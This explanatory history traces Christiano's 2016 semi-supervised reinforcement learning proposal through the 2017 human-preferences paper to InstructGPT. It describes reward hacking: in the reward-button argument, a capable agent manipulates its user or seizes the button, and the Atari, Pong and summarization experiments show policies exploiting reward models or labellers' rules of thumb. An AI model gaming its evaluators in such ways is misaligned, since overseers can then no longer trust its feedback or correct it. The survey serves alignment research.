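# Christiano's 2016 proposal for semi-supervised reinforcement learning and how it led to RLHF

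## The 2016 proposal: learning when most rewards are hidden

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on a task where every attempt earns a score, but the agent sees only a few of the scores. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed it as a research problem in a blog post titled "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", dated 6 May 2016. The post was about what he then called AI control, now known as AI alignment. He wanted a slow, careful judgement of behaviour to define the agent's goal, even though it would be impractical to judge every attempt that way. The agent would have to infer how well it had done on the unjudged attempts from evidence that was easier to obtain.

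The idea matters largely because it led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard part of how companies train chatbots. The step between them was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment.

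In his post, Christiano proposes reducing the number of labels needed by learning to predict the reward. He also argues that, for safety, careful judgement should define the goal, rather than a signal that is easier to obtain. The method could succeed even if the safety argument failed, so it is useful to consider them separately.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so many evaluations

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment responds, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as playing a game from start to finish or cleaning one room. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so that later episodes bring more reward.

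The reward carries very little information. If an episode contains a thousand actions and ends with a score of 0.6, the score does not show which actions produced it or what a better attempt would have looked like. The algorithm has to try variations and compare the results. Luck also affects the results, so it needs many comparisons. Training commonly takes millions of episodes, and thousands is a modest number.

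This is a serious problem when a person has to judge each episode, but not when a program computes the reward, as with the score in a video game. If a reviewer needs an hour to judge one episode properly, 10,000 episodes take about five years of full-time work. The usual solution is to reward something easier to measure that tends to accompany good behaviour, such as a click or a quick thumbs-up. Such a signal is a proxy for the trusted evaluation, which is called the ground truth. Christiano proposed to keep the ground truth as the definition of success but use it sparingly.

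### The problem as Christiano posed it

The post divides episodes into labelled ones, after which the agent sees its reward, and unlabelled ones, after which it does not. The agent's task is to reach a high reward per episode across both kinds, so a policy that does well only on labelled episodes does not solve the problem.

In the random version of the task, each episode has a fixed chance of being labeled. In the active version, the agent requests labels itself, and a good agent keeps both its number of requests and its total training time low.

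Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as a baseline by discarding the unlabelled episodes and learning from the rest, but it will learn very slowly. The research problem is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn nearly as fast as if every episode had a label. Christiano listed five possible approaches.

The simplest approach is to fit a model that estimates an episode's total reward from its record. The labelled episodes train the estimator, and its estimates then replace the missing rewards. Christiano expected this approach to work first. Two other approaches improve the same estimator, either by applying standard semi-supervised learning techniques, which find structure in unlabelled data, or by using the estimator to select the episodes whose labels would improve it most.

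His other two candidates use unlabelled episodes to learn about the world. Many algorithms estimate the value of each situation, meaning the reward still to come from there, and correct the estimate with a Bellman update, which moves it towards the reward the situation brings now plus the expected value of whatever follows. Unlabelled episodes help with the second part of that sum because they show which situations follow which. Alternatively, the agent can learn an explicit model of how its environment responds to actions, which requires no rewards, and use it to plan.

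To compare such algorithms, Christiano suggested minimizing N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes and F is the number of times the agent receives feedback. One label therefore counts as much as a thousand episodes. Suppose an ordinary algorithm learns a task in 10,000 episodes, all of them labelled. Its total is 10,000 + 10,000,000 = 10,010,000. A semi-supervised learner that needs twice as many episodes but only 200 labels has a total of 20,000 + 200,000 = 220,000, about 45 times less. The baseline, which learns only from labelled episodes, does worst. If it still needs 10,000 labelled episodes and only one episode in a hundred has a label, it must run a million episodes, for a total of 11,000,000. Any improvement over the ordinary algorithm therefore has to come from how the learner uses the unlabelled episodes.

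The active version is difficult even in very small environments. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies an agent that receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it gives up a fixed amount of reward. The simplest setting is a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. The best strategy there is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that skips an observation faces the same choice at the next step with less time left to use what it would learn. The hard part is deciding when to stop. One more observation rarely changes which machine looks best, so an agent that judges the value of each observation separately finds each one nearly worthless and stops too early. In the worst case, the agent's losses grow with the number of rounds n as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2)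 when rewards are always visible. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

They also point out that some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for doing so. Every chess game begins from the same position, so knowing how good that position is cannot improve any move. The agent can learn how the environment behaves without penalty, so it can be right to explore first and start observing rewards only once the agent knows which ones bear on its choices.

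### The reward button

Christiano illustrates his safety argument with a user who holds a button and presses it whenever the agent has done something well. If the presses themselves are the reward, this works for a weak agent, because doing the task is the easiest way to get a press. A more capable agent can also get presses by making bad work look good, pressuring the user, or taking control of the button. Training would reinforce these behaviors too, because they increase the number of presses.

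A person could catch this by carefully reviewing what the agent did and what resulted, then giving a low score to any episode in which the agent tricked the user into pressing the button. Nobody can review every episode this way, so the review supplies the reward for a small fraction of episodes and the reward stays hidden in the rest. The agent still observes the button in all of them.

A button press is now only evidence about what a careful review would find, rather than a reward in itself, and on most episodes it is the best evidence the agent will get. If the agent manipulates the user, the reviewer would mark the episode down, and the presses would no longer track the quality of the work, so they would stop being useful for learning. An agent that really aims at the reviewed score therefore has a reason to keep the button informative, and even to help the user press it at the right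 moments. In another essay, "Semi-supervised learning from side information", Christiano discussed using easily obtained signals alongside scarce labels outside reinforcement learning.

*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by Christiano on the wiki Arbital, explains how reviewing a few episodes can shape a learner's behaviour in all the others. The overseer chooses at random which decisions to evaluate, after the learner has made them. If the learner cannot predict the choice, the evaluated decisions cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a learner that behaves well on the former must also behave well on the latter. Christiano writes that he had doubted whether a training process involving humans could form part of the definition of correct behaviour for a sophisticated system, and that this line of thought largely removed the narrow form of that doubt. The guarantee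 holds only when the labelled episodes are chosen at random. An agent that picks its own can tell them from the others, so an active scheme would also need some evaluations that the agent cannot predict.

### How far the argument holds

The approach depends on a ground-truth evaluation that the agent cannot fool. If the agent can also mislead the careful reviewer, the argument about the button applies to the reviewer too. Semi-supervised learning widens the choice of evaluations by making resource-intensive ones practical, but it does not supply a good one, and Christiano concedes in the post that designing one is a serious challenge.

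Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalize the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and in some states the agent observes a false one. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. They prove that the second agent can do as badly as the first, though a reader of Christiano's argument might expect it to do much better. Even when very few states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, in some environments both agents have an average loss per step of 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of states not known to be safe. With a hundred such states, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it has no way to learn which observations are false, so it chooses the state that looks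 best, which may be corrupt.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence to contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues let the agent learn about a state from other states. They prove that it can then recover the true reward if every state can be observed from either a safe state or more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the second case, the agent finds the true reward by majority vote.

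A world with two states, at most one of them corrupt, shows the difference. The observed rewards are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. An ordinary agent sees each state's reward only from inside that state, so either observation could be false, and the true rewards could be (0,0), (0,1) or (1,1). An agent that sees this same pair of rewards from both states can conclude that the true rewards are (0,1), since any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

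Everitt and colleagues count semi-supervised reinforcement learning among the methods that can meet their condition, because a supervisor can evaluate any situation once the agent is back in the lab, where nothing distorts the message. This supports Christiano's conclusion, but the protection comes from an evaluation that reaches the agent by a route its own behaviour has not corrupted. Treating presses as evidence is not enough, and the scarcity of reviews adds no safety. The theorem covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the evaluation. Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor who simply judges wrongly probably calls for other assumptions. The theorem therefore does not cover a reviewer whom the agent has deceived.

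The agent in the argument also differs from the algorithm that Christiano expected to work first. The agent aims for a high reviewed score and treats its other evidence as fallible. The algorithm fits an estimator to a few labelled episodes and trains the policy to make the estimates high. A policy trained that way has no more incentive to avoid exploiting the estimator than the earlier agent had to avoid exploiting the button. If the estimator mistakenly gives some odd behaviour a high score, training will reinforce that behaviour until a label falls on such an episode and the estimator is corrected. How quickly that happens depends on how many labels there are and where they fall, so using fewer labels tends to make the result less safe.

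### Why Christiano needed it

The post supplied a missing part of a larger design. In "ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI", from February 2016, Christiano had described how to build a capable and trustworthy agent in stages, using a scheme that relied on learning from sparse feedback. Christiano (2017) sketched the same kind of bootstrapping in slides from January of that year. An expert trains a weak agent. The two then work together and think for longer, so that they can make better decisions than either would alone, and they train the next agent. The process repeats. The slides link to a code repository named after ALBA, show a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent", and list semi-supervised learning among the problems still to solve.

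The difficulty is that the overseer has to be wiser than the learner at each stage, which takes more time and computation. An overseer that consults the previous agent a hundred times before giving a verdict needs about a hundred times as much computation as that agent. If every action of the new agent needed such a verdict, the method would lose to any competitor willing to train on feedback that takes less time and computation to produce.

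Christiano's rule of thumb is that the share of rounds one can afford to supervise is roughly the cost of running the learner divided by the cost of supervision. If each round costs a to run and supervising it costs a further b, then supervising a fraction f of the rounds brings the average cost to a + fb. Setting f = a/b makes this 2a, so supervision only doubles the average cost. If, for illustration, running the learner costs one cent per round and supervision costs ten dollars, one round in a thousand can have a label. The same balance holds in N + 1000F, where labels and episodes contribute equally to the total when one episode in a thousand has a label. In the earlier example, one episode in a hundred had a label, so labels made up ten elevenths of the total.

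### An earlier version: "Efficient feedback"

Christiano had already described much of the method in a 2015 essay, *Efficient feedback*, which is also on Arbital. The essay begins with question-answering systems, which were commonly trained to imitate human answers to a collection of questions. Christiano objected that this treats every answer that differs from the human one as equally worthless, and that it pushes the system to answer as a person would even when it could do better another way, such as by admitting ignorance instead of guessing. The problem is worse in conversation, because users respond to a machine's mistakes in ways that no collection of human dialogue contains.

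His alternative was to let the system answer and have people score what it said. An archive of human answers can train any number of systems, but scores for one system's answers are of little use for training the next. People also have to keep scoring as the system learns, because it keeps giving new answers. The slot-machine player could stop buying observations because the machines never changed.

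To reduce the burden on human raters, Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict their ratings and using it to train the answering system, with both learning in parallel. He called this straightforward in principle but suspected that making it work well would be "both challenging and informative". He also wondered whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare answers, and saw an advantage in comparisons. Judges should grow stricter as a system improves, so a scale of scores would need constant readjustment, while the question of which answer is better would stay the same. He also mentioned active and semi-supervised learning as standard research topics to draw on.

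*Efficient feedback* already included a learned reward, comparisons, and fresh judgements of the system's own behaviour. It argued for them mostly on practical grounds, since many approaches to AI control need a lot of human involvement and the expense was holding up even the experiments. *Reward engineering*, another Arbital essay, describes the general pattern, in which a learned proxy replaces an objective that is hard to optimize. Christiano expected this pattern to matter especially for control. The May 2016 post added a precise problem with a way to measure progress, and the argument that an agent trained on rare but careful judgements would have reason to be open with the people around it.

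### What Christiano expected

The post is specific enough for later experiments to count for or against it. Its main expectations are these:

- An estimator of an episode's total reward will be the first approach to work.
- A good agent will notice when it has entered a new context, where its old proxies may no longer hold, and will ask for feedback there.
- It will act sensibly while still uncertain about what the reward is.
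- It will communicate with the evaluator, because a better-informed evaluator gives it better evidence.
- Even where the agent could manipulate the reward estimator, training can teach it not to.
- Evaluations can form a chain, in which a very cheap signal predicts a somewhat better one and so on up to a judgement too expensive to make more than a handful of times.

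## From the post to the 2017 human preferences paper

A month after his post, Christiano and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described five problems about accidents in machine learning that they thought were ready for experiments. One of these, scalable oversight, was how to keep a system's behaviour safe when its true objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. They offered semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a framework for studying this problem, and acknowledged in a footnote that their discussion drew heavily on Christiano's post.

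"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. The robot's true objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Quicker signals include whether the user looks pleased and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A semi-supervised learner might first find that asking the user whether the room is clean approximates the detailed evaluation well, and later that looking for dirt is a quicker approximation. It would also have to learn when each signal stops being reliable. The reward-button argument applies here too. Hiding a mess under the rug would make the user's reaction a poor guide to the detailed evaluation, so a robot trying to do well on that evaluation has a reason not to hide it.

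Amodei and colleagues thought that predicting the reward might well be practical, because many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a similar estimator. They proposed starting with easy control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next. An agent could learn a game from a few direct rewards if it relied on the on-screen score, and experimenters could then make that score less trustworthy, for instance by letting the agent change it without changing the real one. Even without an on-screen score, the agent might learn from a handful of requests, such as asking how many points it earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. They then suggested a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards if the agent needed few enough of them.

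### The same name for a different problem

In December 2016, Finn, Yu and colleagues presented what they described as the first algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They cited both the post and *Concrete Problems*, but they changed the problem. In the post's random version, any episode may have a label. Finn and colleagues instead assumed that the reward is always available in some environments and never in others. A self-driving car, for example, might have a reward on closed test courses but none on public roads. The agent can practise as much as it likes where the reward is available, so the number of labels hardly matters. The shortage is in the variety of settings that have a reward.

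Their method first trains a policy in the labelled environments and records what it does there. In the unlabelled environments, it then alternates between fitting a reward function that scores the recorded behaviour above the agent's current attempts and training a new policy to increase that reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It usually relies on demonstrations from a human expert, but this method uses the agent's own earlier successes instead.

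Finn and colleagues also tested a reward estimator, the approach Christiano had expected to work first, with mixed results. When a simulated robot had to jump a wall, the estimator raised the success rate from 56%, for a policy trained only in the labelled setting, to 73%. When a simulated robot had to steer around an obstacle, the estimator lowered the rate from 65% to 29%. Their own method reached 79% on both tasks. They warned that an estimator trained in one set of environments may not work in another, and in these experiments the environments differed greatly. In the jumping task, the wall was 0.2 metres high where the reward was available and 0.5 metres where it was not. Labelling episodes at random would avoid much of this problem, because the labelled episodes would then include high walls too.

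In January 2017, Christiano still considered his own version of the problem unsolved. The same month, in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, Krakovna (2017) summarized Christiano's approach to teaching human values as using semi-supervised learning to rely less on humans.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei, described a system that learns a task from human judgements alone. It has two main parts: a policy, and a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts the reward at each moment. Three processes run at the same time:

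1. The policy acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls the pair a tie, or answers that they cannot tell.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

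The first process sends recorded behaviour to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends the updated reward model back to the first. The processes run asynchronously, so the policy can keep training while a person compares two clips.

The reward model has to output numbers, but the people supply only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects the two. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

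P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then P(A) = e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss in the example is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training moves the two totals further in B's favour. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that people could not compare.

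People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. In the example, this lowers P(A) from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The change matters more when the model is confident. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the option with the lower total, the adjustment reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3, so one slip has much less effect on the reward model.

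Although each judgement covers a whole clip, the model learns a reward for each moment. If a Pong player misses the ball in many of the clips people reject, the model can predict their choices by giving a low reward to frames that show a miss. The policy then receives that low reward whenever it misses, including in the vast majority of play, which nobody watches.

The system trains several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averages their predictions after putting them on the same scale. To choose which clips people compare, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends people the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. For example, if the three models predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 chance that a person will prefer the first clip, the pair is a good candidate, while a comparison of a pair with predictions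 of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would probably improve the models less.

People compared clips most often at the start of training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the rest came at a decreasing rate as training went on. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early and saved some labels for situations it would reach only after it had improved.

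### What the system learned

Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent during training and used afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They compared three sources of training signal: human comparisons, synthetic comparisons that a program computed from the true reward, and the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except in a task with a four-legged robot, where they did better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people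 to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. People supplied 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games the agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but never did in Breakout and Space Invaders. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the true reward, whereas people also favoured clips in which the agent was making progress towards overtaking.

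The method is most useful where nobody knows how to write a reward function. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars.

Some of this evidence is limited. On the benchmark tasks, each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, while results with synthetic feedback are averaged over three or five runs. The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours, so those results do not show how well an outsider could have taught the same behaviours.

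The saving in labels is much less doubtful. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million training steps. This is consistent with the figure of less than 1% in the paper's abstract, but Christiano and colleagues give about 0.1% in the abstract for the conference proceedings.

### Which questions to ask, and when

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributed. They used synthetic comparisons for these tests, so human error cannot explain the results.

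The post had treated active querying as a promising way to save labels, but it did not reliably help. On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement shows that the models are uncertain, but a human's answer may not affect what the policy should do. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the answers, citing a paper by Krueger, Leike and others, but left that for future research.

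When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained policy loses many points and wins few, so early clips contain little evidence about winning. Feedback collected during training, known as online feedback, lets people judge new kinds of behaviour as the policy develops them. *Concrete Problems* had suggested training a fixed reward function in advance as one defence against an agent that tampers with its reward, but warned that stopping the learning might create other weaknesses, as it did in Pong.

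In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano had favoured comparisons over scores because a judge's standards shift over time. The 2017 paper's robotics results suggest that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the judge is perfect. In one test, a program gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, learning to predict these totals worked much worse than learning to predict comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

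Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short one. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which people spent most of their time watching the clip rather than working out what was happening. Using single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

### Where the method came from

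The 2017 paper cites *Concrete Problems* and the work of Finn and colleagues, but not Christiano's post. It cites *Concrete Problems* for the danger of rewarding the wrong thing, not for semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The clearest documentary link between the post and the paper is therefore indirect. The post shaped a section of *Concrete Problems*, and Christiano and Amodei later wrote the 2017 paper with others.

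Christiano and colleagues credited earlier work for much of their method. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had published the same basic approach of learning a reward from human preferences and then optimizing it. They asked people to compare whole trajectories (complete records of an agent's behaviour) and worked on small problems in which the reward was a simple function of hand-chosen features. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Their way of asking for preferences closely followed that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, also from 2012, who had tested their algorithm only on simulated answers. TAMER, a system that Knox and Stone described in 2009, had already learned a reward function from real people. Christiano and colleagues explain that it used ratings rather than comparisons,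 required a person to watch the agent as it acted, and dealt with tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly. Their main contribution was to make learning from human feedback work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Christiano did connect this kind of training with his earlier idea. Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced a research plan by Leike and others at DeepMind. In the comments, Christiano described his scheme for building capable agents in stages. He wrote that for the step in which a strong expert trains an efficient agent, he usually considered "semi-supervised RL, as in our paper". He gave no title, but he probably meant the 2017 paper, since he was replying to Leike, who had co-written it. The phrase also fits *Concrete Problems*, but Leike was not among its authors.

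### What survived from the post

| | The 2016 post | The 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| What a label contains | The true reward for a whole episode | Which of two clips, 1 to 2 seconds long, is better |
| Who supplies it | A careful reviewer with time to investigate | Usually a contractor, who answers in 3 to 5 seconds |
| What the policy learns from | True rewards where available, and evidence about the rest | Predicted rewards throughout |
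| How the system chooses labels | At random or at the agent's request | By disagreement among reward models |
| Cheap signals in the environment | Available to the agent as evidence | Removed where they might reveal the reward |

The 2017 system kept the learned reward estimator almost unchanged, and as Christiano had hoped, a small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of training. The safety argument also depended on a careful judgement to check the quick ones, and the 2017 system had no such check.

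In the terms of the post, a contractor's answer is closer to a press of the reward button than to the review that was supposed to check it. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, to consider only events they could see, and not to worry about how the agent had reached its current situation. This was sensible for Atari, where an agent should not win every comparison just because it is on a later level. But a reviewer checking whether an agent has tricked its user has to find out how the situation came about. If a policy had found a way to look good for two seconds while doing the task badly, contractors would have rewarded it, and training included no better judgement to correct them.

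The experiments also could not test whether an agent would keep a readily available signal reliable. In *Concrete Problems*, the agent would learn to use the score on an Atari screen as that signal. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers covered the score with a black rectangle, because an agent that could read it would hardly need to learn from people. They also hid the ends of episodes, since an episode that stops whenever a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad. These were good precautions for an experiment on learning from human preferences, but they removed the signals whose reliability the agent was supposed to protect.

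Cost helps explain the choice of quick judgements. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run used about $25 of computing and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. These similar costs were close to the balance that Christiano's rule of thumb recommends, and the researchers concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns. At the same wage, 5,000 hour-long reviews would cost about $36,000. The 2017 method made quick judgements affordable, but to use careful reviews for the same $36, it would have had to learn from only five.

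## 2018 to 2022: reward models move to language models

By 2017 the labels for an Atari run cost about as much as the computing. Some of the same researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI next tried to get more out of each hour of human time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play to the comparisons.

They saw two problems with using comparisons alone. A person choosing between clips supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and people can compare only what the agent happens to do. If the agent never leaves the first room of a game, it can't learn from comparisons what to do in the second. Their agent therefore began by imitating the recordings, then trained against a reward model that learned from comparisons, as in 2017.

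### Atari with demonstrations

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, 500 of them at the start, and the reduced schedules used as few as about 1,100. Each comparison used two 25-step clips, so the full schedule covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.68%. In most of the experiments, a program that knew the game's score answered in place of a person.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which imitating a human player cannot do. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and in some games agents learned only when they had them. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which demand a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

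Christiano had suggested using demonstrations to help an agent find high reward, without letting them change what counts as reward. Ibarz and colleagues tested this, and in some runs they also used demonstrations to train the reward model. They did so by automatically generating extra comparisons, which assumed that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the agent from the start of the run, when it had learned only by imitation. The extra comparisons helped in the three games where exploration was hardest, but they hurt in Breakout. The human expert there had never used the winning trick of tunnelling behind the wall, so the reward model learned to prefer the expert's weaker play.

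Human annotators did worse than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in BeamRider. They sometimes favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that made no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized the character's death, which the game's score does not.

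### What happened when the labels stopped

The most informative experiment for the 2016 safety argument trained agents without fresh human feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier because the agent is no longer trained on the model's early mistakes. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose steeply while the true score collapsed, because the new agent found behaviour that the model scored highly and the game did not.

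When comparisons kept arriving during training, the agent exploited the reward model only temporarily. Once an exploit became common in the agent's behaviour, it also became common in the clips sent for comparison, and the judge rated it poorly. Christiano had expected that training could teach an agent not to manipulate its reward estimator, and it did, at least for Atari. However, the judge in most of these runs was a program with access to the true score, so the agent could not fool it.

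Two of the post's ideas for saving labels did not clearly help. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, because choosing those on which several reward models disagreed gave no improvement and slowed training. They also tried semi-supervised training of the reward model, one of the five approaches Christiano had listed, and got no significant gain. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), a master's thesis at Oxford, examined why active querying had given mixed results. The results depended on how many comparisons the task required for a good reward model and how often the agent produced behaviour worth asking about.

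### From game clips to text

Language was a harder test because no program can score a summary reliably. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model already trained to continue text from the internet. Christiano and Amodei were co-authors. Episodes were now very short. The model received a piece of text, wrote a continuation or a summary, and got one score for it. Labellers saw four candidates and picked the best.

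A policy can drift into text that the reward model was not trained on, so Ziegler and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the original GPT-2. This penalty, which the 2017 system lacked, keeps the writing fluent and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

Five thousand human choices were enough for good results in continuing a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training ran for about two million episodes, or about 400 for each choice. Summarization took 60,000 choices, or about one for every 33 episodes.

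The labellers liked the summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues were disappointed because they had wanted summaries that condensed the text in new words. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping the irrelevant opening ones. Copying is a safe way to avoid factual mistakes, and a labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence at a glance. The researchers suspected that their models were exploiting the labellers' simple rules of thumb. The reward model had learned the labellers' judgements accurately, but the judgements themselves were flawed, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

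One accident showed that new feedback helps little when another part of the training loop is broken. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it whatever the prompt. The labellers kept giving it low ratings, which made the problem worse, and the researchers were asleep until training had finished.

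Online feedback gave the best results on summarization, but it complicated the software, made errors hard to trace, and left little time to check the labellers' work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore worked in large batches. They sent a batch of summaries to labellers, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. The feedback was less current, but they could inspect the labels.

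They also put much more effort into each judgement. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and compared their answers with the researchers' own. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The dataset held roughly 65,000 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label, whereas an Atari run in 2017 had needed about five hours of labelling.

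The extra effort produced better summaries. People preferred those of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated the references, the figure was 43%. This is some support for Christiano's emphasis on the quality of evaluation, although the improvement came from making all the judgements more careful, not from using a few careful ones to correct many quick ones.

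### InstructGPT, where labels were no longer scarce

In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to make its GPT-3 models follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote or judged the examples. The model first imitated human answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, much as the Atari agent had begun with expert play. Contractors then ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

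The numbers look quite unlike those in the 2016 post:

| Stage | Amount of data |
|---|---|
| Prompts with human-ranked answers, for training the reward model | about 33,000 |
| Answers ranked for each prompt | 4 to 9 |
| Total answers ranked | between about 133,000 and 299,000 |
| Reinforcement learning episodes, scored only by the reward model | 256,000 |

People had therefore judged about as many answers as the policy produced during reinforcement learning, whereas in 2017 they had judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. If each of the 33,000 rankings counts as one label, Christiano's measure, N + 1000F, comes to 256,000 for episodes plus 33,000,000 for labels. Labels make up more than 99% of that total, so a further reduction in episodes would barely have lowered it.

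The comparison is inexact because most of the ranked answers came from earlier models trained only to imitate people, so almost all of the 256,000 episodes were unlabelled in the post's sense. The same rankings could also be used for many training runs. Even so, labels were no longer a small fraction of the data, largely because reinforcement learning now needed so few episodes.

Language models are pretrained to predict a vast amount of text before they receive any reward. Christiano had hoped that an agent would learn how its world works from unlabelled episodes, so that labels would be needed only to specify the goal. Pretraining taught language models much of this in advance, from text that people had written for other reasons. A pretrained policy already produces plausible answers, so reinforcement learning can select among them instead of finding them by chance. The reward model also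 starts from a pretrained network, so it does not have to learn what words mean from rankings alone. On Atari, by contrast, Ibarz and colleagues had found no significant benefit from starting the reward model with pretrained image-processing layers.

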